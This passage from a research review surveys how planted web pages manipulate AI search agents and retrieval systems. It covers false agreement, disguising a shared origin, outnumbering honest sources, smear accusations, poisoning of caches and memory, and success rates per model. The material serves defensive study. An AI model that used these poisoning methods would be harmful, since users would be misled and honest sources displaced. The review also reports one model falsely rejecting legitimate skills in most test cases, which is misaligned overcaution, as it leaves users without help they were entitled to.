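| Six pages, treated as independent | 729 to 9 | 99% |

At this correlation, any number of pages counts for at most 1.25 independent pages, so even a thousand would raise belief only to about 30%.

Using the discount this way is an approximation. Bara shows that it is exact for measurements with normally distributed errors and equal correlations, but not for yes-or-no claims. It can still come close, as in Shao and colleagues' example of three reports with a correlation of 0.6, where the exact answer was 69% and the discount gives 70%. Wu does not claim that the formula is exact, and has neither estimated ρ from data nor tested the method of sorting documents into blocks.

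Sorting pages by origin matters more than the exact discount formula if the attacker can disguise their common origin. If the system mistakes the six pages for two independent groups of three, they count as 2.3 pages and belief rises to 58%. If it treats each page as having a separate origin, no discount applies and belief returns to 99%. The discount also doesn't account for whether the origin is honest. If an attacker would have published the six pages whether or not the claim was true, belief should stay at 10%.

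### Thirty-two reports from one memo

Bara tested the theory with more than 20,000 calls to a small Claude Haiku model. The model read short memos about fictional companies and estimated each company's total revenue, which it had to calculate from other figures. The memos contained errors, so even a perfect reading would miss the true revenue. Simple formulas then combined the model's estimates into a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time.

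Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. A method's 95% intervals should have a coverage of about 0.95. If their coverage is much lower, the intervals are too narrow and the method is overconfident.

The naive formula treated every estimate as independent. Across 300 fictional companies, its coverage fell from 0.940 with one report per memo to 0.263 with 32 reports on the same memo. With the variances Bara gives, the interval shrank from about 129 either side of the estimate to about 30, where the average revenue was 500. The estimates did not get closer to the truth, because every report contained the same error from the memo. A formula that accounted for the common origin kept coverage between 0.850 and 0.940.

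To check that common origin, rather than the number of reports, caused the problem, Bara kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos. With one memo, coverage was 0.400 for the naive formula and 0.860 for the formula that accounted for origin. With 16 memos, one per report, coverage was 0.927 for both.

Accounting for origin did not fully restore coverage, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes when it reread the same memo. These reading errors had an estimated correlation of 0.719. Allowing for this correlation brought coverage to between 0.940 and 0.953, although Bara chose to test this correction only after seeing the simpler formula fall short.

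The experiment had no attacker, and it combined the reports using formulas rather than a language model. It therefore measures how overconfident a system becomes if it counts dependent reports as independent, but not how often language models make that mistake. The effects of false agreement on search agents, described earlier, are more direct evidence on that point.

Bara also tested whether a program could tell from the text how many origins a set of reports had. The four reports in each set came from either one memo or four different memos. Each report came with a short explanation, and the program grouped reports whose explanations were similar. Bara replaced the explanations with standard texts, worded either similarly or differently, and left the revenue estimates unchanged. These texts were deliberately artificial, so the test can't show how often the program would fail on ordinary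 pages.

Using different wording raised the average number of groups by 1.425, while using four memos instead of one raised it by only 0.040, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At every similarity threshold, the program either merged at least 84.6% of the similarly worded pairs from different memos or separated at least 84.6% of the differently worded pairs from the same memo. A filter like this would respond mainly to wording, which an attacker can choose freely.

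## How planted documents lower the standing of an honest source

An attacker can also try to make a system trust an honest source less. Planted documents might outnumber the source's own, cause the system to refuse to answer, make it distrust legitimate sources in general, contain accusations against a particular source, or imitate that source. There is the most evidence for outnumbering and almost none for imitation.

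Most experiments record only the system's answer, so they can't show whether the model rated an honest source lower or the source was simply outnumbered. Suppose a model gives equal weight to ten documents, and eight of them are planted to support a false claim. The model gives the false answer, but its rating of the two honest documents hasn't changed, and it would answer correctly without the planted ones. None of the studies cited here had a model rate an honest source before and after someone planted documents against it. Some ratings fell in Liu and He's decoy experiment, but they were ratings of a false article.

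### Outnumbering the honest source

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 on health questions, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. With each question, GPT-4.1 received documents that human assessors had judged helpful, false documents written by a language model, or both. The most damaging type of false document was written by a model given only the question and the wrong answer to support. Another model checked whether GPT-4.1's response agreed with the medical evidence.

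| Documents given to GPT-4.1 | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 92.5% |
| One helpful | 97.4% |
| Eight helpful passages, two false | 100% |
| One helpful, one false | 39.1% to 45.0% |
| Two helpful passages, eight false | 4.35% |
| One false | 1.7% |

Adding one false document to the helpful one more than halved the share of correct answers. GPT-4.1 then did much worse than with no documents, so the helpful document did not offset the false one. These figures come from questions worded to suggest the right answer, the most favorable condition for the helpful documents. When the wording suggested the wrong answer, GPT-4.1 got none right with eight false passages and two helpful ones.

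In the lists of ten, the larger group of passages always came first, so its position could have added to its influence. But order made little difference in the pairs, where the two figures are for the helpful document in first and second place. The sample was also small, with only 27 questions, so 4.35% is about one correct answer.

GPT-4.1 was misled less often on a separate set of questions about COVID-19 treatments, still answering 25% correctly when given eight false passages and two helpful ones. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models more carefully on that subject because misinformation about it was widespread. False passages may therefore outweigh an honest source more easily when the remedy is obscure.

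In another test, a ranking model chose the ten passages. About 94% of them came from false documents written by the language model and about 5% from helpful documents. GPT-4.1 answered 13% of neutrally worded questions correctly. But the researchers had put six of these false documents into the collection for every helpful one, so the result applies to a collection that an attacker has already flooded.

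Honest pages can also lose citations to pages that never contradict them. *GEOHunter* (2026) traced a paid promotion network with 1,985 accounts on three Chinese platforms that publish users' posts. Across nine AI search systems, the network supplied 4.5% to 20% of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve, depending on how strictly they attributed pages to it. On eight of the systems, its clients appeared in 52% of answers, compared with 68% for the leading brands in each category. The study did not measure which honest pages the systems would have cited without the network.

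*Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) measured such losses in a simulation. Its visibility score counts the words an answer draws from a page, giving more weight to those near the beginning. An unchanged page lost visibility when competitors rewrote theirs to appeal to AI systems. Even pages rewritten with the study's own method lost 11.4% of their visibility as the share of competitors using such methods rose from zero to 80%. The score does not measure trust, but a source has to appear in an answer to persuade its readers.

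### Answers that reach neither side

An honest source can lose even if the attacker's claim doesn't win. Lee and Kim show how often this happens by sorting answers into four outcomes: the right answer, the attacker's answer, an abstention, or some other wrong answer. These are their results for Qwen2.5-72B:

| Passages in the list | Right | Attacker's | Abstention | Other wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
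| *500 questions* | | | | |
| Six identical copies, forced in | 16.4% | 4.0% | 38.2% | 41.4% |
| Six varied passages, forced in | 19.2% | 22.8% | 30.8% | 27.2% |
| *Full set of 2,982 questions* | | | | |
| No planted passages | 46.7% | 1.2% | 20.4% | 31.7% |
| Varied passages competing for places | 34.9% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 33.2% |
| Six varied passages, forced in | 18.9% | 21.2% | 36.0% | 23.8% |

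Identical copies of a planted passage produced the attacker's answer only 4% of the time, but the model gave slightly fewer right answers with them than with varied passages. Copies may be enough for an attacker who wants only to suppress an honest source. A defence that tracked only the attack success rate would understate this harm.

Planting did not cause all of these failures, since more than half of the answers on the full set were abstentions or other errors before anyone planted a passage. Some answers scored as "other wrong" were correct, because Lee and Kim's scoring program accepts only exact matches with a list of correct answers. When one of them checked 250 supposed errors from runs without planted passages, 15% contained the right answer in a form the program had missed.

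The fall in right answers from 46.7% to 18.9% also has two possible causes. Without an attack, all ten passages are genuine, whereas the forced list has only two that support the right answer. The model might do worse because six passages contradict those two, or because it has lost honest passages that it needed. A list with the same two honest passages and eight filler passages would separate these causes, but Lee and Kim did not test one.

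Abstentions rose only when the researchers forced the planted passages onto the list. When those passages had to compete for places, about four made the list on average, and abstentions fell from 20.4% to 14.2%. The planted passages may have supplied answers to questions on which the model would otherwise have abstained. A heavier or more balanced conflict seems to be needed to make the model abstain, but the two conditions differ in too many ways to say which feature matters.

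Of the questions that Qwen2.5-72B had answered correctly without planted passages, it still answered 30.4% correctly with the forced list. It switched to the attacker's answer on 26.2%, abstained on 31.4% and gave another wrong answer on 12.0%. The attacker's answer therefore replaced fewer than four in ten of the lost correct answers.

Abstaining can be sensible when six documents contradict two, and it spares the user a false answer. But the honest source still loses out, because the system no longer passes on what that source published.

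### Suspicion of legitimate sources

A system that has learned to distrust web content may also reject honest sources. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* calls this false rejection, and counts a case when an answer dismisses something legitimate as fabricated or unsafe. The researchers tested for it with requests for OpenClaw "skills" that involved high-stakes tasks. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant, and skills are add-ons for AI agents.

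Claude Sonnet 4.6 denied that OpenClaw or a suitable skill was legitimate in 8 of 10 cases, and it gave no useful answer in any of them. The search results were real and contained nothing planted. GPT-5.4-mini rejected nothing legitimate when given the same requests. Sonnet's denials therefore resulted from its suspicion rather than from planted documents.

The rate of false rejections depended on the task. In four of the scenarios, the researchers replaced the risky action with a read-only one, such as summarising flight prices instead of booking a flight. False rejections fell from 80% to zero, although Claude still gave no useful answer in three of the four. Claude also rejected nothing legitimate in small tests of another agent system (three cases) and ordinary developer tools (eight cases), so the problem may be specific to OpenClaw.

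When the researchers added three planted pages recommending an invented skill, Claude refused all ten requests. Claude had also failed to give a useful answer to any of the ten before the pages were added, so this result can't show that they made it more suspicious. GPT-5.4-mini recommended the invented skill every time. An attacker could benefit from either response, since a user who can't get a recommendation for the real product may look elsewhere and find the fake one.

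In the main experiment on supplements, investments and other products, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was better at discounting only the planted pages. It often flagged them as possibly coordinated and answered from the remaining sources. On average, its answers moved 0.034 away from the attacker's goal on the scale from 0 to 1. Three other models also became slightly more cautious on average when attacks failed. These scores don't measure whether an honest brand lost a recommendation as a result.

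The most direct evidence that an attack can make a model reject honest pages comes from *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024). Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr asked AI search engines to recommend one of four competing products and varied how many of the product pages contained an attack. When several did, Claude 3 Opus, accessed through the search engine Perplexity, often refused to recommend any product, including those whose pages contained no attack. However, these attacks were mostly hidden instructions, which may be more likely than ordinary false claims to make a model refuse.

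### Accusations against a rival

A site can do little to lower a rival's ranking in a conventional search engine. Nestaas and colleagues knew of no clear way to do it apart from removing links to the rival. But a language model reads any criticism of the rival on an attacker's page, so it can affect the rival directly.

Researchers first tested this with two invented cameras, both of which Microsoft's Bing Copilot always recommended. After they hid an instruction on the first camera's page, Bing recommended that camera about 2.5 times as often as the second. The first camera's rate could not rise above 100%, so the attack must have worked entirely by lowering the second camera's rate, to about 40% or less.

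The attacking text could also be on an unrelated page. In a test with invented newspapers, a separate page contained an instruction to promote one newspaper and suppress the others. Bing cited only the favoured newspaper in at most 25% of runs, most often when the attacking page came last in the results. In 80% of the successful runs, Bing did not mention the attacking page, so a user would have been unlikely to discover why the other newspapers were missing.

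Another test came closer to accusing a source of being unreliable. The researchers added a footnote to their laboratory's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, claiming that the page was the only reliable source of information about their work. Bing Copilot and Perplexity then often failed to cite the laboratory's main website, even though it was the top search result. But the footnote also contained instructions to the model, so the claim itself may not have been the cause. The claim was also on the laboratory's own page, where an outside attacker could not have put it.

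These results may not apply well to current systems, since the agents in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* almost never obeyed hidden orders. But planted evidence did sway many of them, so an accusation written as ordinary evidence might still work. Nestaas and colleagues found some support for this in tests of plugins, which are outside tools that a model chooses by reading their descriptions. Mild self-praise didn't affect the choice, but highly exaggerated claims about a plugin or its competitors did, even without an instruction.

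*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested accusations in a simulated market where AI agents bought food or building work for customers. In one condition, a restaurant's description warned of food poisoning and mentioned health department reports of contamination at nearby restaurants, but gave agents no instructions. A stronger version used a fake emergency notice that a named rival had closed because of an outbreak, with an instruction not to contact it.

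GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted the tactics, typically sending the manipulative business fewer than one of three possible payments. Gemini was more vulnerable to the emergency notice, making an average of 1.6 payments in the restaurant market. Weaker models such as GPT-4o often sent every payment to businesses that used instructions, and also paid more to those that used ordinary persuasion. The study describes the effects of fake credentials and invented popularity in more detail than those of accusations. It also measured what the accuser earned, but not how safe agents thought the rival was.

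Some accusations are true, so a model shouldn't ignore them all. How much weight an accusation deserves depends on how likely the accuser would be to make it if it were false. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of restaurants have a contaminated kitchen, and an inspector reports contamination in 90% of those and 1% of the clean ones. A report from the inspector should raise the probability of contamination from 5% to 83%. A report from a competitor that would accuse 90% of contaminated restaurants and 80% of clean ones should raise it only to 5.6%. An attacker therefore has reason to publish the accusation under an official-looking name. In the simulated market, a competitor made the reports of contamination, so an agent that believed them was trusting a competitor as if it were an inspector.

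Researchers expect attackers to try such smears elsewhere. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of false notes planted in an agent's long-term memory, lists smearing a competitor as an example attack goal.

### Imitating the source

An attacker could copy an outlet's name and design and publish errors under that name. A system that treats the copy and the original as one source would then count the errors against the real outlet. If the system scores sources by agreement, honest sources already lose points when planted ones outvote them, and these errors would lower the real outlet's score further. The "Doppelganger" operation has already produced such copies, and Khan and colleagues' warning about impersonators suggests that some models would mistake them for the original.

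None of the studies cited here measures this kind of damage. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* used invented institutions because its ethical rules barred impersonating real ones. In a related design, *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) replaces the main real brand in a retrieved page with an invented one but keeps the page's address and attribution, so a real source appears to endorse a fake product. Because the address is genuine, this design can't show whether a model would notice a false one.

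An imitation might also benefit from a real outlet's standing without lowering it. To find out whether that standing fell, researchers would have to test how highly the model rates the real outlet afterwards on a subject the imitation never covered.

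## How long the effect lasts

Deleting a planted document removes only the original. The system may still hold copies of its content in several places:

| Where the content remains | What it can affect | What ends the effect |
|---|---|---|
| The model's context | The rest of the session | A new session |
| A stored copy of the page | Questions from any user that call for the page | A fresh download |
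| The search engine's index | Any query that matches the page | A new visit by the search engine |
| An agent's long-term memory | The same user's later sessions | Deletion of the saved note |
| The model's weights | Every answer the model gives | A new or retrained model |

A planted page can also lose its effect while it is still online, because the next search doesn't return it. Researchers have tracked planted pages on live assistants for about two weeks. They know much less about how long the effect lasts once planted text is stored in an assistant's memory or trained into a model's weights.

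### Within one session

Liu and He ran their decoy experiment with two types of prompt. One kept session memory, so the prompt for the fourth query included the model's ratings from the previous three. The other contained only one query and its articles.

Seven of the nine models have usable averages for both types of prompt, which gives 21 comparisons across the three topics. With session memory, the decoy significantly raised the false target's rating in 12 comparisons and lowered it in three. Without session memory, the rating rose in five and fell in six. The average change was +0.17 points with session memory and +0.01 without. The significance test makes each result look more certain than it is, but the averages don't depend on the test.

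No model showed a decoy effect on more than one topic without session memory. GPT-4o kept the effect on one topic instead of three, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings of the target fell on all three. In this table, each pair of figures is the target's average rating beside the random article and then beside the decoy:

| Model | Topic | With session memory | Without session memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 3.02 → 3.51 | 3.06 → 3.14 |
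| GPT-4o | 2 | 2.88 → 3.27 | 3.29 → 3.44 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 3.29 → 3.62 | 3.26 → 3.54 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 3.54 → 3.63 | 4.19 → 3.77 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2 | 3.75 → 4.01 | 4.50 → 3.81 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3 | 4.50 → 4.74 | 5.00 → 4.51 |

Liu and He conclude that session memory amplifies the decoy effect. They say it changed the ratings given beside the decoy, while those given beside the random article stayed similar. GPT-4o's averages on topic 1 fit this description, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's don't. With session memory, GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings beside the decoy changed by at most 0.23, whereas its ratings beside the random article fell by 0.50 to 0.75. Much of the apparent decoy effect in that model therefore comes from lower ratings beside the random article.

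The effect can also occur without session memory. On topic 2, all three Llama models rated the target about half a point higher when it appeared beside the decoy, under both types of prompt.

### Earlier ratings as anchors

Session memory could matter because a model uses its earlier ratings as a standard for later ones. In one version of this effect, called threshold priming, the quality of the documents a judge has already seen shifts its threshold for the next. Liu and He cite a 2024 study of threshold priming in models that rate documents in batches, and warn that it may bias their scores.

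Earlier ratings could push a later one up or down. If the model judges by contrast, a mediocre article looks better after a series of bad ones. If it anchors on its earlier ratings, later ratings move toward them. Anchoring could also prolong a decoy's effect. If the first decoy leads the model to rate the target 3.5 instead of 3.0, that 3.5 is in the context when the model rates the next, similar target, and the model may repeat it.

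Neither contrast nor anchoring explains all of GPT-4o's ratings. On topics 1 and 3, GPT-4o rated the decoy lower than the random article, and the target's rating rose, which fits contrast. But on topic 2 it gave the decoy 3.57, higher than both the random article (3.06) and the target (3.27), and the target's rating still rose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the decoy on topic 1 only 2.00, and the target's rating fell by 0.47, which looks more like anchoring.

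An experiment could separate the effect of the earlier articles from that of the earlier ratings by keeping the articles in the context but removing or altering the ratings. Liu and He changed only whether the session history was present. They also put a decoy on every results page in the decoy condition, so their experiment can't show whether the effect continues after the decoys stop. Testing that would require sessions with decoys in the results for the first two queries and none for the last two.

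### Follow-up queries

A planted page may lose its influence when the user asks a follow-up question or the search agent runs another search. If the new results contain only honest pages, the model may detect that they contradict the planted claim or don't mention it. But one appearance can be enough. In the SearchGEO experiment, many models still recommended the invented product even though only the agent's first search returned planted pages.

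More searches can help or hinder the attacker, depending on whether the agent carries forward what it read earlier. Suppose each search has a 60% chance of returning the planted page, independently of the others. Over three searches, the agent has a 94% chance of seeing the page at least once, but only a 22% chance of seeing it every time.

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, three open systems that run many searches and write a long report. By design, each keeps a store of sources and findings during the run. In Co-STORM, a passage that one of its agents cites in a single turn stays in this store and can reach the final report. In the main test, whenever Co-STORM retrieved the planted text, it cited the page containing that text, and about half of those reports named the attacker's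 product.

Another reason follow-up questions about an invented name favour the attacker is that nobody else has written about it. Someone who asks an assistant about the side effects of a product that doesn't exist may get only the attacker's pages, while the same question about a real product would probably return independent reviews.

### Repeated runs and rewordings

A planted page has a lasting effect on a subject only if the system fetches it for many versions of the question. Zhang and colleagues measure this with a page's recurrence:

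recurrence = questions for which the agent retrieves the page / all questions on the topic

The study used 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling an internet contract or choosing antivirus software. A language model reworded each original question in different tones and levels of detail. On at least ten of the topics, every system retrieved a user-written page, such as a Reddit thread, for two or more questions.

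The researchers then simulated a comment on the most frequently retrieved of these pages, without posting anything online. The agents searched the real web, and when that page came up, the test software added a sentence of about 13 words to the page's search summary.

| System | Planted text retrieved | Report named the product, when retrieved | Report named the product, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
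| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the product of the other two. Adding the text to three pages instead of one raised retrieval to between 66% and 88%.

In another test with Co-STORM, the researchers used 460 questions about medical supplements, adapted from online forums and more varied than those in the main test. The agent retrieved the planted text in only 21.5% of cases and recommended the invented compound in 10%. But when it did retrieve the text, it recommended the compound 46.5% of the time, close to the 50.6% in the main test. The more varied questions therefore seem to have weakened the attack mainly because the agent retrieved the text less often.

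These rates probably overstate how well a real attack would work. The researchers chose the target pages from searches that the agents had already run for the same questions, whereas a real attacker would have to guess from searches for similar questions. They also used GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, to write the reports. Zhang and colleagues did not test how retrieval changes over time.

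The researchers could observe only the citations of two commercial systems. Gemini Deep Research cited 102 user-written pages for more than one question on the same topic, including one video for 19 questions about cancelling an internet contract. OpenAI Deep Research cited user-written pages only three times in 176 reports. A comment on a popular thread would therefore have had many more chances to reach Gemini's reports than OpenAI's.

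There is less evidence about how much ratings change when the same question is repeated. Liu and He ran each prompt 45 times, but their published standard deviations combine differences between runs with differences between articles, so they can't show how stable a single article's rating is. An attacker also can't rely on a page's position in ordinary search results to predict whether an AI system will retrieve it, because *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that Google's generative tools retrieve substantially different results from its ordinary search.

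### Over days on the live web

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, ran the longest of these tests on live assistants. In April 2026 they published three articles on each of nine public sites, 27 in all. One was about an invented technical concept, one about an opinion on a technology debate, and one about an invented product. They then asked ten AI search services five differently worded questions about each subject every day for 15 days.

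Each article contained distinctive phrases or figures that had not appeared in the services' answers or in web searches before publication. These let the researchers tell when an answer used an article's content, even without a citation.

Eight of the ten services cited an article about the invented concept within seven days. The delay ranged from 24 hours to more than five days. Doubao, a Chinese assistant, cited one on the first day, while ChatGPT and Wenxin took three to five days. This table covers the first week, counting only answers from the day each service first cited an article:

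| Service | Answers counted | Cited an article | Used its distinctive details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Grok | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Doubao | 35 | 86% | 66% |
| Kimi | 20 | 65% | 50% |
| Wenxin | 25 | 64% | 48% |
| Google AI | 33 | 45% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 35 | 37% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 35% | 10% |

The rates are somewhat too high, because counting starts on a day when at least one answer cited an article. Yuanbao's 100% comes from only five answers. Even so, most of the services didn't cite the articles consistently after finding them. If each ChatGPT answer had an independent 35% chance of citing an article, a user would usually not see a citation after asking once, but would have an 88% chance of seeing at least one after asking five times. An attacker, or someone looking for an attack, can therefore miss the citations by checking only once.

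The articles on the other subjects mostly failed. Only three services cited an article on the opinion topic in the first week, and only three cited one about the invented product. After the first citation, fewer than 5% of answers on either subject used the articles' distinctive details. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, similarly reported that four English-web tools cited the concept and that articles on the other topics mostly failed.

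Liu and colleagues suggest that existing discussion of a subject dilutes the effect. That could explain the result for the opinion topic, which people had already debated widely. The invented product had no earlier coverage, but questions about which product to buy also match pages about real products. A question about an invented concept may have no other good match. Across all three subjects in the first week, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited a planted article and 7.5% used its details.

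The researchers repeated the test with ten more invented subjects, including foods, places and entertainment, and published three posts on each. Within a week, answers about nine of the ten subjects cited a post or included a distinctive detail from one. Of 2,100 answers, 32% cited a post and 29% used its details. The number of services citing posts on a given subject ranged from none to eight, so the result for the original concept was at the high end.

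The choice of site had a large effect. For five little-known places, the researchers published one article on a site the services often cited and a matching one on a site they rarely or never cited. In all five cases, the first visible effect came from the article on the often-cited site. The most successful of the other sites needed 20 posts, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog produced no citation within a week.

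Publishing more posts on a single site gave diminishing returns. Total citations rose from 24 for a subject with one post to 128 for a subject with 20 posts. But each post count was tested on a different invented subject, so differences between subjects could explain part of the rise.

The shortest delay came from a commercial service that promises visibility in AI answers. For $14, it published 13 posts about an invented research technique within 28 minutes of payment. An hour later, Doubao cited one of them and repeated its false details. This is a single case, and the posts came from accounts that had already published on other subjects, so the researchers' own new accounts might have had slower results.

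These figures don't directly measure standing, because a service can cite a page without treating it as reliable. The researchers counted whether distinctive details appeared in answers, not whether the answers endorsed them. The tests show that ordinary posts can enter live answers within hours or days, but not how long a page left online would keep appearing in them, because the researchers deleted their posts after day 11.

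### Hoaxes and spam outside experiments

Press reports describe similar cases, but they are poor evidence of how often such attempts succeed, since failed hoaxes seldom make the news.

Some of the hoaxes were coordinated. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026), a Reddit group that feeds false information to AI systems got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The group began in January and had 46,000 followers by August. Antipov (2026), in *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством* ("Vance bit Trump and infected him with rabies"), describes what appears to be the same hoax in June. The hoaxers used fake posts, screenshots and a sham website, which together resemble false agreement.

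Others have a commercial motive. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that companies selling peptides spammed a forum for "biohackers" to influence both systems. After an early version of Zhang and colleagues' paper became public, a forum on medical supplements recognised that it was under attack and changed its moderation. That forum's experience led Zhang and colleagues to run a test with 460 supplement questions.

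A single joke can be enough to mislead an AI search tool if few other pages discuss the subject. The novelist Chuck Wendig, who has no cat, needed only weeks to get Google's AI Overview to state that he owned one that spoke limited Cantonese, according to PC Gamer's *Google's AI overview search results are so dumb*. The AI Overview also presented "Kyloren syndrome", a disease from a parody paper, as real. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overview confidently presents made up disease as medical fact* reports that Perplexity didn't cite the paper and that ChatGPT's search identified it as satire.

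A page can also affect AI answers long after people have stopped reading it. Zhang and colleagues recall that Google's AI Overviews once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce because of an 11-year-old Reddit joke, though nobody had planted the joke to influence an AI system.

### After a page changes or disappears

Liu and colleagues deleted all 27 articles after the measurements on day 11 and kept asking questions until day 15. Citations fell, but Doubao still cited deleted material about the invented concept on days 12 to 15, and several other services cited deleted articles at a low rate. Citations on the opinion topic had stopped by day 12.

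In contrast, the product topic's citations came mainly from Qwen before the deletion and from Yuanbao and Doubao afterwards. Yuanbao hadn't cited a product article in the first week, so it may have started citing one only after the article was gone. Liu and colleagues suggest that stored pages or slow updates to search indexes could explain such citations. They measured for only four days after the deletion, which is too short to show when the citations would have stopped.

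In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) measured how long stored pages last. Between September and November 2026, they put pages with unguessable codes on their own servers and asked AI search services to report the codes. They then changed a page without changing its address and asked again. The answer showed which version the service had used, and the server's log showed whether the service had downloaded the page again.

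They also used public pages showing a number that only rises, such as the length of a blockchain. The number a service gives in its answer shows how old its information is.

| Service | How long answers used the old test page | Typical delay on a public counter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 30 minutes | About 1 hour |
| xAI | A day or more | About 8 hours |
| Anthropic | A day or more | About 11 hours |
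| Google | Fetched the page again for every question | Almost none |

The two columns are consistent, because a service that keeps each copy for about a day will answer a question asked at a random moment from a copy that is, on average, about half a day old. Some copies last much longer. When the researchers asked Anthropic's service about 90 frequently changing homepages, 65% of its answers came from copies more than an hour old and 7% from copies more than a week old.

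OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also used a page downloaded for one customer to answer another customer's question. If a moderator deletes a planted comment after 20 minutes, it has no effect unless a service has already downloaded the page. A single download before the deletion could expose other users to the comment for a day. This is an inference, because Chen and colleagues changed pages but didn't delete them. An attacker probably couldn't prolong the effect by asking about the page repeatedly, because repeated questions didn't make OpenAI or xAI keep a copy longer.

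After OpenAI's service had downloaded the new version of a page, about 60% of its follow-up answers still used the old one. A site owner who corrects a page and sees the download in the server's log may therefore wrongly conclude that the correction has reached users.

These delays can also harm honest sources. Chen and colleagues made pages return an error, repaired them, and queried the AI services again. Anthropic's service kept reporting the error throughout testing, which lasted up to about 11 hours. OpenAI's service didn't fetch the page again for about 25 minutes, and in 70% of later trials its answer still described the error. An honest page that is briefly unavailable may therefore be left out when a system weighs conflicting sources, even after the page is back.

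Websites can send instructions on how long others may reuse a stored copy of a page, but the services mostly ignored them. Anthropic's service was the exception. From 17 October, it downloaded test pages again if they carried an instruction not to store them. On public sites with the same instruction, it complied in only 42% of its answers.

Chen and colleagues gave each service the page's exact address. In ordinary use, an assistant first has to find the page through a search index, which may also be out of date. The total delay after a change or deletion could therefore be longer than the figures in the table.

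### Agent memory and training data

A planted claim can outlast the page it came from if an assistant saves it as a note for later sessions. Suppose an assistant reads a planted review, recommends the product, and saves a note that the user prefers that brand. Months later, the note could influence another recommendation even if the review is gone. If the note doesn't record where the claim came from, the model can't reconsider the source.

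*Hidden in Memory*, the study of false notes mentioned earlier, treats this as a separate attack. Companies may already be trying it. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) cites a February 2026 post on Microsoft's security blog, "Manipulating AI memory for profit", which describes "AI recommendation poisoning" as increasing.

Within a single run, the store in Zhang and colleagues' agents could carry a retrieved passage into the final report after the search that found it had ended. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a claim carried over to a later run, and Liu and He did not test ratings saved between sessions. A model might anchor on a saved score as it might on a recent one, or it might give the older score less weight.

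Planted content can also enter a model's training data. Its effect then takes longer to appear and is harder to remove, because deleting the page does not change a model that has already learned the claim. The GPT-4o version in Liu and He's experiment dates from May 2024, but its training data ended in October 2023. A page published on the last day of that data could have affected an answer through training only about seven months later. The GPT-3.5 Turbo version dates from January 2024 and had data only up to September 2021, a gap of more than two years.

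Yang and Menczer's experiment showed that models without web access rate outlets from what they learned in training, so training could directly change how a model rates a source. It could also affect which answer a model chooses when sources later conflict, since models tend to favour answers that match what they already know.

A model may not learn a claim that appears in its training data. A few planted pages would be a tiny part of that data, and honest pages may contradict them. A model is more likely to learn a long-running hoax. Zhang and colleagues cite the case of an editor whose hundreds of false articles about Russian history went undiscovered on Chinese Wikipedia for more than a decade. Developers could have collected the articles many times in that period, but that doesn't show that any model learned their claims.

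The live tests can't settle the question, because 15 days is too short for a developer to collect new pages, train a model on them and release it. Researchers could still ask later models about the concepts invented for those tests, with web search switched off. A model that gave the distinctive details would probably have learned them in training. If a model couldn't give any details, that would be weaker evidence, because Liu and colleagues deleted their articles after only 11 days.

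## Differences between model families

Planted documents can mislead models from several companies at once. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a televised consumer investigation from March 2026. The investigation's makers invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and published fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials for it. Several chatbots then named it among their top recommendations.

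*MIRAGE* (2025) tested whether planted documents refined using feedback from one model also work on others. Documents refined with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, succeeded 85.9% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attacker may therefore not need access to the model that a target system uses. But the same documents can succeed often on one model and almost never on another, and a model that resists them in one test may fail in the next.

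### The same pages on thirteen models

The SearchGEO experiment gave thirteen models identical planted pages. This table shows how often each model recommended the attacker's invented product or service:

| Model | All six attacks | False agreement | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6.4% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
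| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 14.4% | 29.5% | 40.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
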